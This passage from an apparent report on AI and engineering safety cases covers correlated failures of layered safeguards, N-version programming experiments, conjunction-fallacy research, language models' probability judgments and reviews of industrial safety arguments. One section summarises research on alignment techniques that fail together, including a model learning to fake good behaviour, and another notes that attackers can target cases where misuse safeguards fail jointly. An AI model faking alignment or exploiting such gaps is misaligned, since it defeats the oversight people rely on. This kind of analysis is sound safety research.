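A second argument can reduce the damage from a flaw in the first if it covers some of the cases in which the first fails. Ord and colleagues praise a 2008 study of whether the LHC could make a black hole that would swallow the Earth. The study first argues, from several physical theories, that any such black hole would evaporate almost at once. If that is wrong, the black hole would have to lose its electric charge quickly to be dangerous when made in a collider but harmless when made by cosmic rays, and known physics makes that unlikely. If that is wrong too, a black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

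How much a second line of support adds depends on whether the two lines fail together. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, testing and code analysis would leave only 0.5 percent doubt if they were independent, but having only 90 percent confidence in their independence lowers overall confidence to about 89.5 percent. Bloomfield and Rushby add that wrongly assuming independence can do more damage when each line is weak. Two lines at 49 percent confidence each give 74 percent if they are independent, but the true figure could be anywhere from 49 percent, if they cover the same ground, to 98 percent, if they cover entirely different ground.

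The rival company's layered case shows what a common cause does. Suppose its filter and its account monitoring each have a 10 percent chance of failing to stop a serious attack. In each case, two of those ten percentage points come from the possibility that an intruder steals the administrator's password and switches everything off. The other causes of failure are independent. The company could add more safeguards under the same password:

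| Safeguards, each with a 10% chance of failing | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, with the shared password |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.65% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.00% |

The second safeguard is worth having even with the shared password. The fourth adds almost nothing, because no number of safeguards under one password can bring the risk below 2 percent. A reader who assumed the safeguards fail independently would think four of them were 200 times safer than they are.

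### When good news lowers confidence

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, found a case in which an argument with two lines of support is weaker than the better line alone. By contrast, a machine with a backup that can do the whole job is never less reliable than the better of its two parts.

They modelled a safety case for software that has to act in an emergency. The claim is that the software fails on fewer than one in 1,000 of the times it is needed. One leg of the argument is that the software has passed thousands of tests. It depends on an oracle, which is whatever the testers use to decide whether an output is correct. The other leg is a formal check that the software matches its specification, the document that defines what it should do. This leg depends on the specification being correct.

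A second line of support usually helps. In one example, each line alone leaves 12 percent doubt, and the two together leave 4.5 percent. If the two were independent, they would leave only 1.4 percent, so they overlap, but adding the second still removes more than half of the doubt.

In another example, an assessor starts with 80 percent confidence in the claim:

| Evidence | Confidence in the claim |
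|---|---|
| None | 80.01% |
| The program passes the formal check | 96.59% |
| The program passes all 10,006 tests | 99.96% |
| Both | 96.71% |

Each result on its own reduces an assessor's doubt. But an assessor who has already seen the test results and then learns that the check succeeded has almost 90 times as much doubt as before.

This result follows from what the assessor believed beforehand. The assessor was almost certain that the specification was correct, but thought that a program written to a correct specification had less than a 1 percent chance of passing the check, because it would almost certainly contain some fault, however minor. Littlewood and Wright also assumed, to be cautious, that any program would pass a check against a wrong specification, so a pass was more than 100 times as likely if the specification was wrong. The assessor's probability that the specification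 was wrong therefore rose from 0.04 percent after the tests to 3.7 percent after the check. If the specification is wrong, the oracle is probably wrong too, and a wrong oracle would have let the program pass every test, so the 10,006 successes prove much less.

The drop occurs only if the assumptions behind the two legs are likely to fail together and such a failure would explain the second result better than a safe system would. The first leg must also have already given a lot of confidence. Littlewood and Wright concede that some of the beliefs in their example look unrealistic, and they take no position on whether the effect happens with real experts. They found no example of the reverse, in which successful tests lower the confidence gained from a formal check.

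The result doesn't justify leaving out the second leg. The program is equally safe whether or not the assessor hears about the check, but an assessor who hears about it knows more. A developer who omitted it to keep the 99.96 percent would be hiding a reason to look at the specification again.

### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Experiments can partly answer whether separate efforts fail independently. The question mattered to software engineers because of N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program without consulting each other and the system takes a majority vote of the outputs. If the programs fail independently, a majority will almost never be wrong at once.

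Knight and Leveson tested this in their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million further tests and compared every output with that of a separate, heavily tested program.

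The programs were good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1 percent of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently. Eight programs failed at once on two tests. About half of the faults the researchers found involved more than one program. For instance, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically correct but goes wrong when a computer rounds the numbers.

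Critics led by Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a pioneer of N-version programming, objected that the students had worked casually on a small problem, with too little testing, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that reported failure rates, and that the UCLA group had not tested whether programs failed independently. A NASA team had tested for independence with 20 other programs and had also rejected it. Knight and Leveson accepted that using students was a limitation, but said the UCLA experiments shared it.

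Their data also show that voting helped. A single program failed on about 700 tests in a million on average, and a group of three on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, a group of three would have failed on about one test in a million. Someone who multiplied the failure rates would have correctly expected an improvement, but would have underestimated the group's failure rate by a factor of about 40.

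Programmers who never meet can still find the same parts of a problem hard. Suppose that 90 percent of inputs are easy and 10 percent are hard, and that each of two programs fails on 1 percent of the easy inputs and half of the hard ones. Suppose also that their failures are independent within each group. Each program then fails on 5.9 percent of inputs overall. If their failures were also independent overall, both would fail on 0.35 percent of inputs, but both fail on 2.5 percent, even though neither program affects the other. Spare hardware parts avoid this problem more easily because physical wear is largely random. NASA's study *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that the success of spare parts does not automatically carry over to software, where failures come from design faults.

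Testing can't always settle whether failures are independent, either. In commercial aviation, the most critical systems are allowed to fail about once in a billion hours. If two programs each failed once in 32,000 hours and their failures were independent, both would fail together about once in a billion hours. Checking that would take more than 100,000 years of running time. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such low failure rates, and that subjective arguments are too weak to justify it instead.

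### Safeguards made from similar models

AI makes extra versions easy to produce, so several groups have recently returned to the question. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 task to 69 combinations of coding tool, AI model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entrance test. On a million tests, at least two programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. The AI programs were closer to independence than the students' programs had been. Yet taking the majority answer of three programs reduced the average number of failures only threefold, from 387 to 131, compared with seventeenfold for the students' programs. When the AI programs failed together, more of them failed at once, often because many had mishandled the same difficult or ambiguous part of the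 specification. Even so, more than two thirds of the possible groups of three never failed.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar pattern across 224 programming problems and 12 models. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 88 to 91 percent, less than half the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, the vote achieved less than 30 percent of that gain. The choice of models made much more difference than the programming language or the wording of the instructions. The problem may get worse as models become more capable. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which discusses software that AI models write, defend and test, cites a comparison of many pairs of models in which errors were more correlated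 among more capable models.

The same applies to safeguards meant to stop misuse. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes an earlier study of a model with seven safeguards. In all 15 pairs the researchers could measure, the two safeguards tended to fail on the same cases. Most of the association disappeared when the researchers compared cases of similar difficulty. That helps explain why the safeguards failed together, but it gives little reassurance to anyone relying on them, because an attacker can concentrate on the hard cases.

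Besides guarding against misuse, developers train models not to cause harm of their own accord. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) considered whether different techniques for doing this would fail under the same conditions. They begin with the appeal of defence in depth, the policy of stacking protections, which OpenAI names as a core principle. Ten techniques that each fail one time in ten would all fail at once one time in ten billion if their failures were independent, but one time in ten if they always failed together.

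They compared seven techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. Three techniques are cheap and fit easily into the way companies train models now. In the first, people rate the model's answers. In the second, another AI rates them, and in the third a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. All three could fail if:

- the model learned early on to fake good behaviour
- capabilities rose far above the human level (for the first technique) or advanced in a sudden jump (for the other two)
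- judging an answer turned out to be no easier than producing one
- later training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, made the model misbehave more generally
- the model carried the lessons of its training into new situations in a dangerous way

A safety case that listed these three techniques as separate lines of support would be longer than a case with one of them, but perhaps not much stronger. Dung and Mai suggest that debate and representation engineering would make a better pairing. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, which could expose a model that was faking. Representation engineering changes the activity inside a model that corresponds to concepts such as honesty, so it doesn't depend on anyone being able to judge the model's answers. Their analysis still leaves both methods vulnerable to dangerous generalisation, however, and nobody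 has shown that debate works in a leading general-purpose model.

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on reasoning rather than experiments. They count a condition as a way of failing if it creates a non-negligible chance of failure. Two techniques could share five such conditions and still rarely fail together, if all five were unlikely or if each technique usually survived them. The comparison is therefore more useful for finding combinations of techniques that might fail together than for estimating how likely they are to do so.

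### When another layer is worth adding

The rival company's filter and account monitoring have a 2.65 percent chance of both failing. Adding a second filter under the same administrator's password would lower the chance of total failure to 2.05 percent. Suppose the company instead added separate evidence that the model lacked the skill to help with a serious attack, and had 90 percent confidence in that evidence. A stolen password would not give the model new skills. If this leg were independent of the other two, the chance that all three failed would be about 0.27 percent. The second filter would therefore leave almost eight times as much risk as the separate evidence, even though each addition has a 10 percent chance of failing and the two might take up the same number of pages.

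The company could also lower the risk without adding a leg, by putting the filter and the monitoring under separate passwords held by different people. This would remove most of the common cause and reduce the risk to a little over 1 percent, while adding perhaps one sideclaim to the safety case.

An extra layer lowers risk to the extent that it still works in situations where the existing layers fail. If it fails in all the same situations, as when a second team repeats a test with the same faulty equipment, it makes the case longer without lowering risk. Knight and Leveson mention that redundancy sometimes makes a system less reliable, because every added component can break. An extra layer can also do harm in other ways. For example, a second filter might slow the service so much that staff keep switching both filters off.

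The number of legs rarely shows whether one fault could defeat several of them, so the safety case has to provide that information another way. It can list, for each leg, the faults that would defeat it and the other legs those faults would also defeat. This makes the document longer, but omitting it would give the reader less to check without removing the shared password.

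## Experiments on how people judge long and detailed arguments

A reviewer who has put a number on each claim in a safety case can combine the numbers with a formula. Most readers will instead form an overall impression of how convincing the argument is. Psychologists have long studied the errors in such impressions. People tend to overestimate the chance that several things will all turn out as expected, and they give too little weight to possibilities that nobody has mentioned to them.

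### Chains of likely events

Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, asked people to choose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a series of such events. The choices suggested that people judge the probability of a series to be too close to the probability of its parts, so they overestimate the chance that every event in a series will happen and underestimate the chance that at least one will.

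For example, a person might choose between two bets. One pays $10 for drawing a red marble from a bag that is half red. The other pays $10 for drawing a red marble seven times in a row, putting the marble back each time, from a bag that is 90 percent red. The second bet wins about 48 percent of the time, so the first is slightly better, but someone with the bias Bar-Hillel found might well take the second. Seven independent claims, each with a 90 percent chance of being true, likewise have about a 48 percent chance of all being true.

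*Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits* (Strigini, 1996) surveys this research for people who assess safety, and attributes the error to anchoring. People start from the probability of one event and adjust too little for the others. A reader of the coding company's safety case might start with 95 percent confidence that the model does not help beginners, and come down to 90 percent after considering the other three claims. The product rule gives 81 percent, so the reader would have about half as much doubt as is warranted.

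Anchoring makes conjunctive arguments look stronger than they are, but it makes arguments based on layered safeguards look weaker, as long as the safeguards are independent. If three independent safeguards each have a 90 percent chance of stopping an attack, the chance that at least one stops it is 99.9 percent. A reader who starts at 90 percent and adjusts too little might estimate only 95 percent.

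People may overestimate the chance that several events will all happen even when they know the separate events well. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, gave some participants more experience of the separate events. Their estimates for the combinations then tracked the true probabilities more closely, but they overestimated as much as before. An engineer who knows every component of a system could likewise rank its weak points correctly and still be too confident that none of them will fail.

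### Linda and the forecasters

People can overestimate the probability of a conjunction by a little or a lot. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) looked for a starker mistake, which is to judge a conjunction more probable than one of its parts. They called this the conjunction fallacy.

Their best-known problem describes Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. The researchers asked 142 students at the University of British Columbia whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the second option, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

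Training in statistics helped only when the comparison was easy to see. In one version, participants ranked the two statements along with six others. Of 32 doctoral students in decision science, 85 percent ranked the feminist bank teller above the bank teller, about the same as among students who had never studied statistics. When participants saw only the two statements, 36 percent of 64 graduate students with statistical training made the error, compared with 82 percent of 119 undergraduates.

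Expertise in the subject didn't help much either. Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 physicians short case histories, such as that of a woman with a blood clot in her lungs, and asked them to rank possible symptoms by probability. On average, 91 percent ranked an unlikely symptom as more probable when it was paired with a likely one. For example, they ranked partial paralysis with shortness of breath above partial paralysis alone.

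The experiment that most resembles reading a safety case took place at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most of the 115 participants were professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and their average estimate was 0.14 percent. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations, and their average was 0.47 percent. Nobody contradicted themselves, because each forecaster saw only one question, but the group given the more detailed scenario rated it more than three times as likely as the other group rated the suspension alone.

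A detail is persuasive when it fits the rest of the story or supplies a cause, not merely because it adds words. When Tversky and Kahneman left out the description of Linda and called her only a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone ranked "feminist bank teller" as less likely than "bank teller". In another problem, 58 percent of 115 students thought that a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the researchers gave the age for a second, unrelated man instead, the figure fell to 29 percent.

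### When detail makes a safety case too convincing

An author could add detail to the earlier claim that a developer would need at most seven days to detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline. For example, the author could write that an analyst would notice the attack on Monday, the safety team would revise the safety case by Friday, and the duty manager would switch the model off on Saturday. This version is less probable than the original claim because it describes only one of the many ways to meet the deadline. But it shows how the developer could meet the deadline, and the forecasters' answers suggest that many readers would find it more believable. Similarly, Tversky and Kahneman note that a lawyer who fills in guesses about a suspect's motive makes the case more coherent, though each guess can only lower its probability.

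In the Linda problem, the extra detail is part of what people are judging, but much of the detail in a safety case is evidence. If the coding company reports a trial with 60 volunteers, a reader has good reason to be more confident that the model doesn't help beginners. Readers go wrong when an unsupported account of what will happen also makes them more confident, or when they are more confident that all the claims are true than that the weakest one is. So two safety cases of equal length may differ greatly in how much they mislead readers, depending on how much of each is evidence and how much is a plausible story.

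Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce the error, and they say that the results don't show how common it is. The high error rates therefore don't imply that 85 percent of reviewers misjudge long safety cases.

### Branches missing from a fault tree

Safety engineers often set out hazards in a fault tree, a diagram that starts from a failure and branches into its possible causes. In *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe an experiment they published in 1978 on whether people notice when such a tree is incomplete.

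The tree showed why a car might fail to start. It had six main branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, the engine, and mischief such as vandalism) and a seventh for all other problems. Ninety-three people saw the whole tree. Two smaller groups of students saw trees with three of the six main branches removed. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch they saw.

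People who noticed the gaps would have moved the missing failures into "all other problems". The table compares the share that people who saw the incomplete tree gave to that branch with the share it should have had, judging by the answers of people who saw the whole tree. The last row is for professional car mechanics with about 15 years of experience on average, and it compares their answers with those of 13 other mechanics who saw the whole tree.

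| Who saw the shortened tree | Branches removed | "Other" should have been | "Other" was |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The first group of students thought that the three branches they saw accounted for 86 percent of failures, while people who saw the whole tree attributed 53 percent to the same three. In a second study, leaving causes out of the tree also lowered people's estimates of how likely a car was to fail to start.

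Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people, but their figures show that the mechanics did a little better. The mechanics moved about 41 percent of the missing failures into "other", while students who saw the same shortened tree moved only 16 percent. With so few mechanics, the difference could be partly luck. But a later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they too failed to adjust fully.

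The coding company's safety case has a gap of this kind. It lists three ways the model could add to cyber risk, which are helping beginners, helping experts and attacking on its own. But a customer could also sell software containing insecure code that the model wrote, and attackers could exploit it. None of the three subclaims covers this, so the sideclaim that the list is complete is false. A reader who sees three headings, each with its own test results, may well not think of a fourth. Adding a line for "other risks" wouldn't solve the problem, because the students had such a line and underused it.

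Checking that a list is complete is hard for specialists as well. Strigini suggests that an engineer who judges a fault tree complete is probably relying on what complete trees for similar systems have looked like. He gives the example of testing a control system by switching on each input by itself. The test looks systematic because it covers every input, but it can't reveal a fault that appears only when two inputs are on together.

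This evidence suggests that shorter safety cases are not always more reliable, because the effect of shortening one depends on what is cut. Cutting a speculative story removes a reason for overconfidence, but cutting a hazard from a list makes readers overconfident, and they won't notice that anything is missing.

### Breaking an event into parts

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offered a more general account of how descriptions affect judgment. They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Each description has some degree of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems, and a person's judgment of how probable A is compared with its alternative B is:

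P(A rather than B) = support for A ÷ (support for A + support for B)

Replacing a short description of an event with a list of its parts, called unpacking, tends to make the evidence for the event seem stronger, because the list brings to mind possibilities that the short description didn't. Experiments confirmed that people judge an event more probable when its description is unpacked, and less probable when the description of the alternative is unpacked.

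Suppose that "the model will contribute to a serious attack" has a support of 1 for a reviewer and "it will not" has a support of 9, so the reviewer judges the probability of an attack to be 10 percent. If the author unpacks the attack into one by a beginner, one by an expert and one by the model acting alone, and the three have a combined support of 2, the judged probability rises to 2 ÷ 11, or 18 percent. If the author instead unpacks only the safe outcome (nobody tries, the model can't help, the filter stops them, or staff close the account in time), its support might rise from 9 to 15. The judged probability of an attack then falls to 1 ÷ 16, or about 6 percent. In this invented example, the author could nearly double the reviewer's estimate of the risk, or cut it by more than a third, without changing any facts.

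Unpacking failure into a list of hazards tends to make a system look more dangerous, while unpacking success into a layered argument tends to make it look safer. Either change may make the reader's judgment more accurate. The students who saw the whole fault tree, for example, were better informed than those who saw half of it. But unpacking can also push estimates too high. *Beyond Calibration* (2026), which includes a review of this research, notes that when people judge three or more mutually exclusive possibilities that cover every case, their probabilities add up to more than 100 percent. A reviewer can catch this by adding up the estimates.

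### Is the conjunction fallacy a misunderstanding?

The psychologist Gigerenzer (1991) argued that most of these supposed errors do not violate probability theory. On one long-standing view, the theory applies only to how often something happens in a series of cases, so it does not apply to whether one particular woman is a bank teller. Other objections concern language. "Probable" can mean plausible in everyday English, and a listener who hears "bank teller" next to "feminist bank teller" may take the first to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. Participants who understood the words in these ways gave sensible answers to a different question from the one the researchers intended.

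Tversky and Kahneman had anticipated several of these objections. They reworded the first statement so that it plainly covered bank tellers whether or not they were active feminists. Of 75 students, 57 percent still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. They also asked 62 of the physicians if they had assumed that a symptom was the patient's only one, and 60 said they had not.

They also ran an experiment that never used the word "probability". Students chose a sequence of colours and won $25 if it came up in repeated rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start, so it could win only if the shorter one did too. Of the 125 students playing for real money, 65 percent chose the longer sequence, presumably because it contained more green, the more common colour.

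People's reactions afterwards also suggest that they had made a real error. When 24 physicians learned what they had done, they did not defend their answers, and most seemed surprised and dismayed. The students were less troubled, and one accepted the rule but said, "I thought you only asked for my opinion."

The critics have a stronger argument about frequencies, meaning counts of cases. Tversky and Kahneman asked students to estimate how many men in a British Columbia health survey had had a heart attack, and how many were both over 55 and had had one. The table shows the percentage of students who gave a higher figure for the second question.

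| | Answering in percentages | Answering in numbers out of 100 men |
|---|---|---|
| Asked only the two questions | 65% | 25% |
| First asked how many men were over 55 | 31% | 11% |

The error rate falls from about two thirds to about one in nine across the four versions, although the facts about the men stay the same. Tversky and Kahneman think that counting people helps students see that one group lies inside the other. In Strigini's summary, Gigerenzer's explanation is that people are naturally good at counting events and bad at reasoning about the probability of a single event. Strigini replies that vivid or recent cases can still distort people's counts. Tversky and Koehler also found that unpacking distorts judgments of frequency less than judgments of probability.

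In *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates*, Costello and Watts (2017) accept that the conjunction fallacy is a reliable finding, but note that its rate ranges from very low for some events to 80 percent or more for others. They propose that people roughly follow the rules of probability, but that random noise in their estimates sometimes makes a conjunction seem more likely than one of its parts. This would explain the fallacy without assuming that people are swayed by good stories. A reviewer whose estimates are that noisy still needs a written calculation as much as one who is swayed by stories.

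The frequency results suggest that, instead of asking reviewers how convincing the coding company's case is, a regulator could ask them to imagine 100 models with the same test results. Reviewers would estimate how many would help beginners, how many would help experts, and for how many every claim would hold. By analogy with the health survey, asking about the parts before the whole should reduce the error. However, nobody has 100 such models to count, so the answers would still be guesses. Splitting a judgment into steps also risks what some writers on AI call the multiple-stage fallacy, in which a person gives every step too low a probability and multiplies them into a figure that is far too small.

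### Do these results apply to safety reviewers?

The people in these experiments judged marbles, strangers, patients and cars. Reviewers of safety cases have more time and can ask questions. In 1996, Strigini noted that researchers had observed very little of how practitioners in different disciplines make such judgments. He used the laboratory results as counterexamples to the belief that experts' intuition is generally trustworthy, not as measurements of how often safety assessors are wrong.

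He expects experts to be fairly good at finding flaws, because they recognise patterns they have seen before. He trusts them less to weigh a mass of evidence and decide that an accident is extremely unlikely, since they seldom find out whether they were right. An assessor might approve 20 products over a career, judging each very unlikely to cause an accident in the next 50 years. If none has caused an accident so far, that is weak evidence of good judgment, because there would probably have been no accidents even if the assessor had been much too optimistic.

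More information doesn't necessarily make an expert's judgment more accurate, and Strigini cites a body of research on physicians in which it did not. He also reports that people trust a set of evidence more when its parts agree, even when they agree only because they are correlated. A reader of a safety case may therefore be reassured that the filter and the account monitoring both passed their tests, without asking whether one stolen password would defeat both. This habit leads people to overvalue layers that are not independent. Anchoring causes the opposite error, in which people undervalue independent layers.

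A direct test would give reviewers either a short or a long version of the same safety case, with the same flaw in each, and compare how many found the flaw in each version. None of the experiments described here did that. In the study that Graydon and Holloway discussed, master's students did assess assurance arguments, but only to test a formula for calculating confidence.

### Language models

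Language models can also draft and review safety cases, so it matters whether they make the same mistakes as people. Recent models usually do well on standard versions of the conjunction problem. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested five of them in English. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never rated a conjunction as more probable than one of its parts, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 5 percent of the time and Mistral Large 10 percent. All five did worse on a second test, which used sets of questions where the probability should consistently rise or consistently fall as some factor increases. Each model put between 28 and 33 percent of the answers in the wrong order.

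The good scores on the first test may partly reflect familiarity, since the Linda problem is one of the most famous in psychology. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested a decision model called Jev on two versions of the problem. Both asked whether a person was more likely to have a certain occupation or to have that occupation and belong to an activist group. Jev answered the original version correctly all 500 times and an edited version incorrectly all 500 times. Swapping the order of the options never changed its choice, though in the original version it lowered the average probability Jev gave the correct answer from 94 to 87 percent. A system that had learned the rule would have answered both versions correctly, because in each the conjunction can't be more probable than the occupation alone.

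Familiarity with the Linda problem can also mislead a model when the question doesn't involve the conjunction fallacy. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes a rewritten version that states that Linda is active in the feminist movement, then asks whether it is more probable that she is a bank teller or that she is active in the feminist movement, which the problem has already said she is. The researchers present the response of o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, as an example of "reasoning delirium", in which a model reasons incorrectly because the question resembles a well-known puzzle.

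Researchers disagree about how consistent GPT-5's probability judgments are. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) discusses a study by Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, who compared GPT-5 with human participants on conjunctions and related problems and concluded that it has a consistent internal model of probability. The benchmark's own results, on inferences involving the word "probably", contradict that conclusion. The paper also notes that the earlier study used a single fixed prompt format, which is a serious limitation given Jev's reversal between two versions of one problem.

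*Latent Coherence* (2026) examined the law of total probability, a rule closer to a safety reviewer's work. Ord and colleagues used this law to combine the risk if a safety argument is sound with the risk if it is flawed. Seven leading models differed about 4.5-fold in how well they obeyed it. Persistent violations were specific to particular questions and unrelated to how long the model reasoned. They were also a sign that the model's answer was wrong.

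That last finding is useful because a user can detect an inconsistency without knowing the right answer. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites earlier work in which more consistent models also made more accurate forecasts, and other work in which training made models more consistent. However, *Beyond Calibration* notes that making a model's stated probabilities better match how often it is right can leave violations of the rules of probability unchanged.

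A company that used a model to review its safety case could therefore ask the model how confident it is in each claim and then how confident it is that all of them are true, and repeat the questions in different words. If the model gave 85 percent to the weakest claim and 90 percent to the whole set, the company would know that at least one of the figures was wrong. But a model could answer consistently about the three cyber risks on the coding company's list and never mention the insecure code that the list leaves out. To look for such omissions, the company would do better to ask the model for its own list of hazards before showing it the safety case.

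## Inspections of engineering safety cases and attempts to shorten them

Experiments with marbles and fault trees can only suggest how people read a safety case. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006) read three real safety cases and counted the reasoning mistakes in them.

### Three industrial safety arguments

The team found eight publicly available safety arguments and chose three that non-experts could follow. The first supported a plan to let aircraft over Europe fly with less vertical distance between them. The second was for a radioactive waste store in the Opalinus Clay, a rock formation in Switzerland, which would have to meet its safety requirements for ten million years. The third came from a preliminary study for a safety case covering all of European airspace, and contained two alternative arguments for the same conclusion.

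Two members of the team read each case separately, highlighting any step that looked faulty and noting why. They then agreed on which of these steps were fallacies, meaning errors of reasoning such as citing evidence irrelevant to the claim. They judged only the reasoning, not whether the aircraft or the waste would be safe.

| | Vertical separation | Waste store | Whole airspace |
|---|---|---|---|
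| What they read | 9 pages of diagrams | 22 pages of bulleted prose | 2 pages of diagrams |
| Flaws found by reviewer A | 15 | 2 | 10 |
| Flaws found by reviewer B | 18 | 0 | 8 |
| Flaws found by both | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Different flaws in total | 29 | 2 | 14 |
| Flaws per page | 3.2 | 0.1 | 7.0 |

(Reviewer A originally marked three flaws in the waste store's argument, but the pair later agreed that one was sound reasoning.)

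In the vertical separation argument, 16 of the 29 flaws were reasons that did not support the claim above them. For example, the argument included four reasons for believing that there was enough direct evidence that the flight crew training design was valid. Three of the four were only that somebody had specified some aspect of the training, which doesn't show that the training is any good. The other 13 flaws were four hasty generalisations, four ambiguous uses of language, three wrong conclusions, one irrelevant distraction and one omission of key evidence.

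The whole-airspace arguments had six ambiguities, four distractions and two omissions. Each also relied on the assumption that airspace is safe as a whole if every part is safe, and neither covered the handover of aircraft between controllers in adjacent regions. Both flaws in the waste store's argument were omissions. For instance, it included an explanation that a panel of experts had chosen which scenarios to study, but did not list any that the panel had rejected.

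Only eight of the 45 flaws were found by both reviewers. Part of the difference came from how they counted. The vertical separation argument used one faulty inference 15 times. Reviewer A marked only the first few instances, while reviewer B marked them all. But the reviewers also disagreed about which wording was ambiguous. Each found two ambiguities in that argument, and none matched.

So little agreement suggests that both reviewers missed some flaws. In the whole-airspace arguments, reviewer A found ten flaws and reviewer B found eight. Four flaws were on both lists, so B found 40 percent of the flaws that A found. If B also found 40 percent of all the flaws, there were 20 in total, and neither reviewer noticed six of them. If some flaws were easier to see than others, the true total is probably higher.

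### Did the larger arguments have more flaws?

The longest of the three arguments had the fewest flaws. The shortest, the two-page diagrams, had 14, the most per page. The nine-page argument had the most in total, with 29, or 15 if the repeated inference is counted only once.

Greenwell and colleagues gave the sizes in pages and did not count claims, so readers cannot calculate the number of flaws per claim. A page of diagrams may also contain a very different amount of argument from a page of prose.

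Three cases are too few to show whether size and flaws are related, even with better measurements. If they were unrelated, there would still be a one-in-six chance that the longest case had the fewest flaws and the shortest had the most. The cases also differed in other ways. Both airspace documents were preliminary. The waste store's argument had several lines of support, and both reviewers found it the most compelling. Greenwell and colleagues also chose cases that outsiders could follow, which may have excluded the complicated ones that critics worry about most. They did not record whether any flaw removed the support for a top-level claim, so the count of flaws does not show how many of the arguments failed.

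The kinds of flaw are more informative than the totals because they suggest how much cutting would help. An editor could delete the five distractions. Deleting the 16 irrelevant reasons would also shorten the arguments, but might reveal that a claim needed evidence nobody had supplied. Another 13 flaws needed clearer wording or a different conclusion. Eleven were omissions, hasty generalisations or failures to consider how parts interact, and repairing those would probably make the arguments longer.

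Greenwell and colleagues later compiled a list of 33 fallacies for reviewers to check for. It includes both "verbose argument", in which irrelevant material could distract readers from a weak claim, and "oversimplification", in which engineers cite results from a model without showing that it matches the real system.

### Later counts

In *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025) searched 20 years of publications for safety arguments with recorded defeaters. They found six, including their own team's work on small drones. They often came across partial safety cases with no mention of defeaters, which they had to exclude. Their aim was to classify defeaters, and six arguments would be too few to show whether larger arguments have more defeaters.

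For *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases*, Viger, Joyce and colleagues (2025) wrote an assurance case for the system that stops the Large Hadron Collider's particle beams from damaging the machine. The case has 506 elements, including 146 claims and 105 defeaters, and took about 92 working days to write. Three senior experts from CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider, then reviewed it.

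The experts confirmed all 102 defeaters the writers had considered relevant. They also decided that two of the three the writers had dismissed were relevant, turned three claims into defeaters and added one new defeater. By this count, the writers had correctly identified 102 of 108 relevant defeaters, or 94 percent, though this leaves out any that both groups overlooked. Ten of the confirmed defeaters did not appear in detail in the public documents the writers had worked from.

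This case has 105 recorded doubts, or defeaters, compared with two in the waste store's. The writers recorded these doubts on purpose and answered most of them with evidence. A study that measured quality by counting defeaters would rate this case far worse than the waste store's, penalising the writers who looked hardest for doubts.

### Do safety cases make systems safer?

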